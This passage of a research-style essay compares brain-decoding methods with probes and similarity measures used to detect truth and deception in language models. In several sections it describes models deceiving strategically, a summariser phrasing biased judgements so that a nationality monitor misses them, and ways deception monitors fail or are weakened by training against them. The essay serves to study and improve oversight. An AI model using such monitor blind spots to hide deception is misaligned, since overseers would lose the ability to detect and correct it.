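All of these methods fit a map to the new person. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to do without one in *Toward Generalizing Visual Brain Decoding to Unseen Subjects*. They used scans of 177 people who had watched the same four films, and trained a network to match each scan with the film frame then on screen. Everyone's data went through the same layers. Given a scan from a new person, the network had to pick the right frame out of 100, so guessing would succeed 1% of the time. The network succeeded 2% of the time after training on one person and 45% after training on 167. Further refinements raised the 45% to 50%.

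Jalouzot and colleagues acknowledged that pooling might be worthwhile with hundreds of participants, and for vision this seems to be right. But the result only partly supports the idea that individuals hold the same content in different coordinates. The network receives no examples from the new person, so it cannot learn that person's particular map. It has to rely on whatever already lines up between brains after software has warped them to a standard shape.

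In another experiment, Kong and colleagues trained the network on the 20 people whose responses were most similar to the new person's. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 2% when they trained it on the 20 least similar people. This also suggests that similar brains have partly similar coordinates, and that the network uses this similarity.

*Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) presents a compromise that needs a few examples from the new person but no further training. For each voxel separately, one network takes 200 pictures and the voxel's response to each, and estimates what the voxel responds to. A second network takes all these estimates, along with the voxels' responses to a new picture, and predicts a vector that describes the picture. Because the second network has an estimate of what each voxel responds to, the voxel's location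 in the brain doesn't matter. The new person also doesn't need to have seen the same pictures as anyone else.

The researchers trained the system on three people and tested it on a fourth, repeating this with each of the four as the test subject. It ranked the right picture first among 907 in 22.7% of cases and put it in the top five in 54.0%. Guessing would give about 0.1% and 0.6%. The system also worked on people from another study, which had used a different scanner.

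Hyperalignment connects brains through their responses to common inputs, without requiring a description of what those inputs contain. The new system instead connects them through an image model's description of each picture. A similar method for deception probes would need labelled examples of deception from the new model, though perhaps not many.

### From perception to private thought

Most of these methods still need recordings from the person they are meant to read. One variant of hyperalignment removes the need for shared stimuli, though the new person must still be scanned. It matches brain areas by how their activity rises and falls with activity elsewhere in the brain, which researchers can measure even while people rest. In the test with short film segments, this matching was 10.4% accurate, not far below the 13.7% for matching by responses. In 2020, however, Haxby and colleagues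 wrote that nobody had yet established whether maps made from resting scans hold for a wide range of stimuli and tasks.

A more serious limit is that most of these studies decode perception. *Cross-Subject Generalization in Decoding Perceived Speech from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) gives three reasons why heard speech is a popular target: decoding it helps researchers understand how the brain processes speech, recordings are plentiful, and the brain signal follows the sound closely. Perception is also easier to align across people, because researchers can show two people the same film and know which moments to pair, but they can't present the same private thought to both.

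Decoding across people is much harder for imagined speech. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) tested decoders on three public scalp-electrode datasets. When people silently spoke one of four words, decoders trained on other people identified the word 25.9% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. In the most successful cross-person test, only two of 15 participants scored significantly above chance. Decoders trained on the same person were also unreliable for inner speech, so the recordings seem to contain too little readable signal for better alignment to help.

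Decoding across people sometimes works for imagination too, though. In *Hyperalignment of motor cortical areas based on motor imagery during action observation*, people imagined moving their right arm during fMRI. After hyperalignment, classifiers trained on other people did better than classifiers trained on the same person. The network for speech implants also worked on separate inner-speech recordings once the researchers had fitted new transformations for each person and day. In the arm study, the experimenters could pair one person's imagined movement with another's because they decided what people should imagine, but there are no such pairs for spontaneous thought.

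Deception by a language model raises a similar difficulty. Given the same prompt, one model may lie while another answers honestly, and an alignment map fitted on their answers would then match a lie with an honest statement. Developers can avoid this by aligning the models on texts that both only read, including texts about lying. But a model may represent a lie it reads about differently from a lie it tells, so the map could be accurate for the first and wrong for the second.

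## The view that decoding alone does not reveal content

An alignment map lets researchers use one individual's decoder on another, but the map transfers whatever the decoder detects. If a deception probe actually responds to evasive wording, even a perfect map will only produce a second probe for evasive wording. Sceptics first want to know whether the decoder's output shows what the state represents in the original individual, before asking whether it carries over to another.

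Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that decoding alone does not reveal what a pattern of neural activity represents. They call the opposite assumption the decoder's dictum, which holds that if researchers can decode some information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They find the dictum in individual studies and in reviews, including some by the people who developed the methods. They use a modest notion of representation, in which a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

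### The best case for the dictum

Neuroscientists rarely spell out why they accept the dictum, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument for it.

1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, the activity contains information about them.
2. If the brain represents something in patterns across many neurons, some procedure must be able to decode it, because the brain has to decode it too.
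3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, roughly as a neuron does. If a linear classifier can extract the information, other neurons could extract it too.

It follows that linearly decodable information is in a usable format, and so the pattern probably represents it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. The retina's output contains all the visual information the brain will get about an object, but later stages have to reformat it before it identifies the object. Neuroscientists would reject a version of the dictum for non-linear classifiers, because a flexible enough classifier could extract almost any information from almost any neural activity. They trust linear classifiers because these seem too simple to find information that the brain itself could not.

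### What a classifier exploits

Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy as well. A linear classifier is trained to separate the conditions using any difference that helps, whether or not the brain uses that difference.

Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where neurons respond to the orientation of edges. These neurons sit in columns too fine for a typical voxel to resolve, yet classifiers can tell from fMRI which orientation a person saw. Researchers have proposed that this works because voxels sample the columns unevenly, because V1's map of the visual field has a bias, or because the edges of the picture cause the difference in signal. V1 does represent orientation, so the decoder gives the right answer here, but it may do so through an accident of how the data are laid out.

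Decoding accuracy can mislead us about which brain regions encode motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Yet in one experiment, classifiers reached 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. The dictum would therefore still fail if it were restricted to the regions with the best decoding. Failure to decode information also doesn't show that a region lacks it. Recordings from single neurons show that some face regions in monkeys strongly encode the identity of a face, but fMRI classifiers could not decode identity there.

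Part of this argument depends on how scanners measure brain activity. No neuron receives voxel values as input, so the comparison between a classifier and a neuron is loose. The comparison is nearly literal in a language model, because the probe takes the same vector as input as the next layer does. That layer begins by multiplying the vector by matrices, so it could extract whatever a linear probe can. The case for the dictum is therefore stronger for models than for brains.

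A probe can still decode information that the model could use but doesn't. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (a, b), and both are 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The rest of the network computes its output from 3a + 0b. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads b and separates true from false perfectly, but the output would be the same if b were always zero.

### Tying patterns to behaviour

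One remedy is to check whether the decoded information is related to people's behavior. Ritchie and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged shapes. Classifiers could decode a shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area. But only the later area showed a pattern in which decoding succeeded when people answered correctly and failed when they answered wrongly, which suggests that people relied on the information there.

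A link between decoded activity and behaviour is better evidence than decoding alone, but Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is enough. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone perceives a visual illusion, although V1 mainly encodes simple features such as brightness and orientation. An early region can carry information that correlates with behaviour because later regions transform that information into something people act on.

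Their solution requires a psychological model of how people make a judgement, and the model must predict behaviour from the structure of the brain patterns. One approach compares distances between patterns with people's own ratings of how similar the items are. Another uses reaction times. According to a standard theory of perceptual decisions, people answer faster when the evidence lies far from the boundary between two answers. In experiments with fMRI and with magnetic recordings of the brain, people did answer faster when their brain pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary.

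The classifier was not trained on the reaction times, and if it relied on a recording artifact, there would be little reason to expect it to predict them. The evidence is still correlational, because a region that merely mirrors the one people rely on could pass the same test. Ritchie and colleagues say only that such studies point the way forward. A comparable test for a truth probe would check whether the model's answers are hardest to change through argument on the statements furthest from the probe's decision boundary.

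### Decoding across pictures and captions

Researchers can also rule out accidental differences by cross-decoding, which means training a decoder on one kind of stimulus and testing it on another. Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues, in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, showed six people more than 8,000 stimuli each, some of them photographs and others short captions. Their decoders turned brain activity into a vector that described the scene. The team checked whether this vector was closer to the right scene than to a wrong one, so guessing would succeed half the time.

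Decoders trained only on captions were 73.3% accurate on photographs, and decoders trained only on photographs were 68.0% accurate on captions. A decoder that relied on colours or the look of printed words would have failed this test. Decoders trained on both formats also worked when people imagined a scene, with 72.5% accuracy.

A decoder that works on both pictures and captions may not show that the brain has an abstract code for scenes, independent of pictures and words. One reviewer, whose comments *eLife* published with the paper, objected that people may form mental images as they read and describe pictures to themselves as they look. The decoder could then succeed on both formats by reading visual imagery. The task may have encouraged this, because participants had to press a button when a picture and a caption shown one after the other matched.

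Nikolaus and colleagues accepted the point. They now call the shared patterns "modality-invariant", meaning only that the patterns overlap between formats, and say that their methods cannot distinguish this overlap from true abstraction. They also note that their main goal was a working decoder, and that the decoder works either way.

Deception probes face the same objection. A probe that works on sales pitches, role-play and exam answers has passed a harder test than one tried on a single kind of text. But if researchers in all three settings told the model to mislead someone, the probe may be detecting that instruction rather than deception.

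### Control tasks

Language model researchers found a related problem in probes for grammar. Their probes labeled words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. The activations might encode parts of speech, or they might only identify each word, and the probe might have learned from its training labels that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a comparison to help separate these explanations. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 tags, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe of the same design to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its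 accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network can memorise almost anything, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may have come from making individual words easier to recognise.

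Hewitt and Liang's measure assumes that only the probe can solve the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompt-based probing method scored 74.5% on random labels, so by their measure it would be the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The model may therefore help solve a task even when the labels are random.

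Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC on one model and 0.26 on another.

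The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. This claim is too strong because a control task can show only that a probe did more than memorise. A probe that detects whether most people believe a statement, rather than whether it is true, could also be highly selective.

### What early lie detectors found

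Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that small neural networks could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, even on topics the networks weren't trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b. At the last layer, a probe trained on other topics correctly classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts, but only 40.8% after the word "not" was added to them. Across two topics and three layers, five of the six scores on negated statements were worse than guessing, as one might expect if the probes partly ignored the "not".

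Levinstein and Herrmann next trained new probes on the original facts and on negated sentences about companies. These probes reached only 52.6% to 60.1% accuracy on negated facts, depending on the layer. They conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

More training data would remove some of these coincidences, but they doubt that it could remove them all. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and settled truths are also widely believed, easy to check online and found in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would do well on every usable test but go wrong on disputed questions, where a developer would most like to know what the model represents as true.

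A method called contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, avoids labels altogether. It takes a statement and its negation and trains the probe to give them probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimise

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0. But a probe can make both small without any information about truth. If it gives 0.97 to every plain sentence and 0.03 to every negated one, the first term is zero and the second is 0.0009. Levinstein and Herrmann found almost exactly this at the last layer, where the probe's average output was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues had normalised the activations to prevent this, but normalising did not help here.

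A better normalisation might help, but consistency would still not distinguish truth from other properties. For any statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed, the probability that x is true and has P and the probability that x is false or lacks P add up to 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as consistent as a probe for "true".

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. This person makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips. The forecasts are based entirely on what the uncle says, but he does not believe them, and he buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can turn activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does.

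None of this shows that language models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking the truth may help a system predict the next word, so being trained to make such predictions does not rule out having beliefs. They regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for a representation to count as a belief. A representation can meet these conditions to a greater or lesser degree.

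| Condition | What it requires | An example that passes | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The reading is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Capital cities score as true when they are the right ones | Right and wrong capitals get similar scores |
| Coherence | Readings are logically consistent, survive rephrasing and extend to combined statements | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" score alike | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both score as true |
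| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects | One direction separates true from false for both cities and plants | The direction works for comparing numbers but not for locating cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output | Shifting "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain | The same shift leaves its advice unchanged |

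Accuracy does not require the model to be right about everything. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest starting with obvious questions, just as someone learning to interpret an unknown language would start with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. They prefer accuracy to reasonableness because accuracy is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform well.

The early probes scored well on accuracy but failed on coherence. Uniformity, the requirement that a model track truth in the same way across topics, is partly practical. A model could track truth differently for each topic, but then nobody could read its beliefs on a new topic. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from a study in which the direction for truth differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

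Proponents of this view say it is difficult to check how a model uses decoded information, because nobody understands well how a model as a whole produces its output, and because the same belief can lead to opposite behaviour. A model with a correct belief about the answer can give that answer if its goal is to inform, or avoid it if its goal is to deceive. Researchers can alter the activation and observe the output, but they need some idea of the model's goal to predict how the output should change.

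Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions do not require a belief to keep the same coordinates when the weights change, or two models to share coordinates. They considered adding a condition on stability during training but decided against it. By their standard, a model may still have beliefs even if a frozen probe fails after an update, and a probe that keeps working may not be reading beliefs at all.

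### Information, usability and use

In 2023, Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations in a language model to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to perform its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Harding had linguistic properties in mind, such as whether a noun is plural. Researchers can easily test whether a model uses a pattern for this kind of property. If they change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are".

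Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition corresponds to Harding's information condition, and both accounts include use. Herrmann and Levinstein have no separate condition for misrepresentation because a model that marks statements as true or false can obviously mark one wrongly. Their coherence and uniformity conditions have no counterpart in Harding's account. Unlike a belief, a representation of plural nouns does not have to be logically consistent with thousands of others.

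*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. In the loosest sense, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The strictest sense requires the system to use the information.

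If representing something only means carrying information about it, misrepresentation is impossible. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who puts on glasses that flip the image and then reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system has misrepresented the object's location, yet its activity carries as much information about that location as before. A lie detector for language models needs to distinguish carrying information from representing correctly, because it has to tell a model that represents the facts wrongly from one that represents them correctly but outputs something else.

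Baker and colleagues treat linear decoding as a standard way to study representation in the middle of their three senses. The dictum's defenders can therefore still claim that a linear probe can show that information is in a format a model could use. Baker and colleagues don't rank the senses, since each suits different research. But a developer who says that a model believes its own answer is false is using the strictest sense, and needs evidence that the state affects what the model does.

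### Why intentions are harder to label

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers can label "Paris is in France" as true without knowing anything about the model, but to label an example as deceptive or not, they have to make claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which are what the probe is supposed to reveal.

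Behaviour alone doesn't show whether an animal or a model is trying to deceive. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run off to play. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. They raise the same doubt about a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of phrasing, and the summaries would read the same either way.

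It is also unclear whether the sleeper agents that Anthropic's probes detected were being deceptive, since they may have been responding to their trigger by trained reflex. A model told to act as a secret agent may be playing a part without meaning to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be honest.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a common workaround, counting a reply as a lie if researchers instructed the model to deceive and it then got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. This is a sensible way to establish knowledge, since the model's own answers show what it knows. But the intention to deceive comes from the instruction, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction.

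Even a truth probe that works perfectly can miss deception, because it flags only falsehoods. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

Accuracy is harder to apply to intentions than the other three conditions for belief. Researchers could wait to see whether the model does what the probe predicted, but a model may drop a plan or never get the chance to carry it out. They would have to vary the situation, for example by making deception pointless, and check whether the behaviour changes as the supposed goal implies.

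### Monitors that do not read content

Developers can reply that they need a warning rather than a theory of belief. Engineers already use decoders to let people move a cursor or an artificial limb with their brain activity. Such a decoder works if the cursor or limb moves as the user wants, and Ritchie and colleagues point out that these systems involve no claim about what the brain represents.

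Despite their doubts about evaluation, Smith and colleagues think that a deception detector with any signal at all could reduce risk. Developers could use it to flag suspicious behaviour during safety tests or after release. Cooney (2026) takes a similar position in *Did you lie?*, which found that probes that detect instructed lies do much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Such detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but they may still be useful alongside other tools, according to the paper's online summary.

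This is a reasonable defence, and many useful alarms detect something that merely accompanies the danger. But a user sees at once when a cursor moves the wrong way, whereas nobody may notice when a deception monitor fails to flag deception. The only reason to trust the monitor is its record on known cases, which covers only situations like those in the tests. A monitor that responds to instructions to lie would miss a model that deceives on its own initiative, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

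The developer also has to retest such a monitor after every change to the model, because an update can break the link between deception and the accompanying feature that the monitor detects. Training the model against the monitor's score is riskier still, since the model could lose that feature and continue to deceive. A low score would not justify telling a regulator that the model meant no harm.

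## Does similar geometry mean shared content?

Haxby and colleagues argue that brains share content because the relations among response patterns are much the same from person to person. But this similarity doesn't prove that the content is shared, since two systems could arrange the same items in the same way while tracking different properties of them. The question also matters to developers, who can measure how similar two models' activations are without labelling any text. That would be very useful if a high score meant that a deception probe for one model would work on the other once their activations were aligned.

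### Comparing systems by their distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares each system's responses only with other responses of the same system. The review *Representational geometry* points out that RSA therefore needs no alignment map. RSA has four steps.

1. Present the same n items to both systems and record each system's response pattern for every item.
2. Within each system, compute a dissimilarity for every pair of items. A common choice is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two patterns across voxels or neurons. It is 0 for patterns with the same profile, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for opposite ones.
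3. Arrange these values in an n-by-n matrix, one for each system.
4. Take the n(n − 1)/2 values above the diagonal of each matrix and correlate the two lists. Brain-imaging studies commonly use Spearman's rank correlation, according to *The topology of representational geometry*, which depends only on the order of the values.

Machine-learning researchers often use linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Let X and Y hold the two systems' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's mean. Then

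CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the two systems can have different numbers of units. CKA is also a comparison of relations. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of activations, and CKA equals the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ when we treat each as one long vector.

Some changes to one system's activations leave these scores as they were.

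| Change to one system | RSA with 1 − r and ranks | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | Same score | Same score |
| Multiply all activations by one positive number | Same score | Same score |
| Rotate the axes | Score can change | Same score |
| Add the same vector to every activation | Score can change | Same score |
| Stretch some directions more than others | Score can change | Score can change |
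| Distort the dissimilarities but keep their order | Same score | Score can change |

Rotation can affect RSA here because r depends on each pattern's mean across units, which rotation can change. Rotation would have no effect if RSA used ordinary Euclidean distance instead of 1 − r.

### Monkeys and people

The best-known RSA result comes from *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008), which compared human and monkey responses to the same 92 pictures in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The monkey data came from 674 single neurons in two animals, and the human data from fMRI of four people. These recordings could not be matched unit by unit, but each produced a matrix of 4,186 dissimilarities, one for each pair of pictures. The two matrices had a Pearson correlation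 of 0.49.

In both species, the patterns fell into animate and inanimate clusters, with faces and bodies forming smaller clusters among the animate items, even though the analysis used no category labels. Differences between items within some categories also matched across the species, with a correlation of 0.51 among animate items and 0.20 among inanimate ones. Among the twelve human faces, the correlation was −0.05. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest that the two species may represent individual faces differently, but the test was weak because twelve faces give only 66 pairs.

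In the same study, human IT cortex and early visual cortex had a correlation of 0.38, even though the early areas hardly separated animate from inanimate items. Pairs of one animate and one inanimate item were more dissimilar than other pairs by an average of 36 percentile points in IT, compared with about 5 in early visual cortex. The researchers think the two regions share information about shape. A substantial correlation can therefore come from one shared property, even if the regions differ on the distinction that matters most in one of them.

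Behaviour can help establish which property matters. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that people tend to judge objects as similar when the objects evoke similar patterns in human IT. Early visual cortex predicted the judgements less well. Ritchie and colleagues ask for this kind of link to behaviour, which the correlation between species does not provide.

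### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a common representation of the world, whatever data they learn from. Their main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The overlap was greater for better language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to.

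Larger models can also score higher for reasons unrelated to the world. If we shuffle one model's inputs to make the pairing random, the average CKA is √(p₁p₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and p₁ and p₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the two models' activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, the chance score is about 0.10 if both models have 100 effective dimensions, and 0.49 if both have 500. Deeper models have a further advantage because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

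*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for both effects by measuring how far each score exceeded the scores from shuffled pairings. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models come to agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

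That conclusion may depend on the correction. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the best-matching layers need not be the ones with the highest chance score, so correcting the maximum can subtract too much from larger models' scores. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared layers fixed in advance, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its original direction. They consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

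*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested the neighbour result with more pictures. The overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still far above chance. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The overlap held steady when the researchers always compared the nearest 1% of items. Shi and colleagues reply that keeping ten neighbours while adding items makes the test finer, which explains at least part of the drop. Both accounts are consistent with models agreeing on broad categories and differing on details. The overlap fell much less for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, and that comparison is more relevant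 to moving a probe between language models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes the middle position that structure converges across the whole collection even though distances do not. Its evidence comes from minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the neighbour test.

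Different training objectives could give networks the same neighbours for each item but different distances. Shi and colleagues prove this for an idealised form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to place matching items close together. If one objective gives a squared distance of D between two items, the other gives 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant. This keeps the distances in the same order but compresses the larger ones most. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 4 become about 1.26 and 1.96. RSA based on the ranks of these distances would give a perfect score, while CKA would not. Several of the paper's theoretical predictions failed on real networks.

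A high score can occur even without learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another and trained models only 0.612. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even in a random network, so CKA partly measures the similarity of the inputs. The trained models' 0.612 is therefore poor evidence that they learned the same things. They may still have learned something in common, because training may replace similarity that comes from the inputs with a smaller amount that is learned.

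Even perfect convergence would not settle whether representations share content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic hypothesis has no criterion for what gives a representation its content. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a neuron in primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Its activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and elements of texture, and the correlations alone don't show which of these it represents.

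### Truth and sentence length

Suppose system A encodes only whether a sentence is true, and system B encodes only whether it is long. Each has two units.

| Sentence | A's response | B's response |
|---|---|---|
| Two long true sentences | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Two short false sentences | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| One long false sentence | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| One short true sentence | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

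If a researcher tests only the long true and short false sentences, the two systems will have identical dissimilarity matrices. In both, 1 − r is 0 for two sentences of the same kind and 2 for any other pair, so RSA and CKA both give a score of 1. A Procrustes map fitted on these four sentences would also fit perfectly, but it would turn A's truth probe into a length probe for B.

A and B differ on the other two sentences. In A, the long false sentence is at distance 0 from the short false ones and 2 from the long true ones, and in B these distances are swapped. Including all six sentences lowers the rank correlation between the matrices from 1 to −0.11. To calculate CKA, we can write truth and length as 1 or −1 for each sentence. The two values match on four sentences and differ on two, so CKA is ((4 − 2)/6)², or 0.11.

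A few exceptions are not enough to separate length from truth in a large collection. If a set of 100 sentences contained 49 long true ones, 49 short false ones, one short true one and one long false one, CKA between a representation of only length and a representation of only truth would be 0.92. Natural text contains many such associations, and adding more of it doesn't remove them. The researcher has to suspect length and choose sentences in which it doesn't vary with truth.

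### Networks that rely on one pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, created this kind of failure in real networks. They trained one image classifier normally and another on the same images with a single pixel added, whose position indicated the category. The second classifier identified every category perfectly when the pixel was present but performed near chance without it, so it had learned almost nothing besides the pixel's position.

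The researchers had chosen the pixel positions so that the distances between them resembled the distances between categories in the normal network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normal ones. The score was much lower when the positions had no relation to the normal network's geometry, or when the test images lacked the pixel. They repeated the experiment with recordings from monkey IT cortex and a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkey data as well as a normal network did.

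Such a coincidence may not need deliberate arrangement. In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues did not copy the pixel positions from any brain but followed the ordinary hierarchy of categories, with animate kinds near one another and faces closer to other faces than to bodies. The resulting network matched human IT cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Real properties such as colour, texture and shape may follow the same hierarchy, since cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in all three.

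The researchers acknowledge that their experiments show only that a high RSA score can arise this way, not that any published match did. Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA cannot establish that a network and a brain recognise objects by the same mechanism.

Defenders of shared content can reply with holism, the view that a state gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other states, much as a word may get its meaning from its relations to other words. If so, two systems with the same geometry have the same content by definition, even if one relies on a pixel. Most neuroscientists instead think content depends on what a state corresponds to in the outside world. Dujmović and colleagues add that holists still have to explain why the geometries stop matching when the test images change.

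If holism is right that matching relations are enough for shared content, then shared content would be less useful to a deception monitor. A developer wants to know whether the model is trying to deceive someone, and a state that tracks long sentences doesn't answer that, however well its relations match those in another system. It is safer to interpret a high similarity score as showing that the two systems distinguish the tested inputs in similar ways.

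### What a score implies about decoding

Similarity scores have a precise connection to probes. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) start with a list of target values, z, one for each input. For deception, z could be 1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones. For each system, they then find the linear decoder that best predicts z, with a penalty on large weights.

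With the penalty that leads to CKA, the best weights for X are proportional to Xᵀz. If there are equal numbers of honest and deceptive texts, these weights point along the difference between the two means, which is the simplest way to build a probe. Up to a constant, the decoders' outputs are XXᵀz for one system and YYᵀz for the other. The dot product of these outputs,

zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz,

measures how far the two decoders agree. Harvey and colleagues show that its average over random targets, uncorrelated from one input to the next and with equal variance, is the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ. This is the numerator of CKA, and dividing by the corresponding values for each system compared with itself gives the full formula. CKA is therefore a normalised average of how well simple decoders agree across all possible labellings of the inputs.

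An average can hide a complete failure on one labelling. Suppose two models both encode a text's topic as 10 or −10 along one axis. Along a second axis, one model encodes deceit as 1 or −1, while the other encodes sentence length as 1 or −1. The test texts include every combination of the three properties equally often. Topic has a variance of 100 in both models and the other properties have a variance of 1, so

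CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) ≈ 0.9999.

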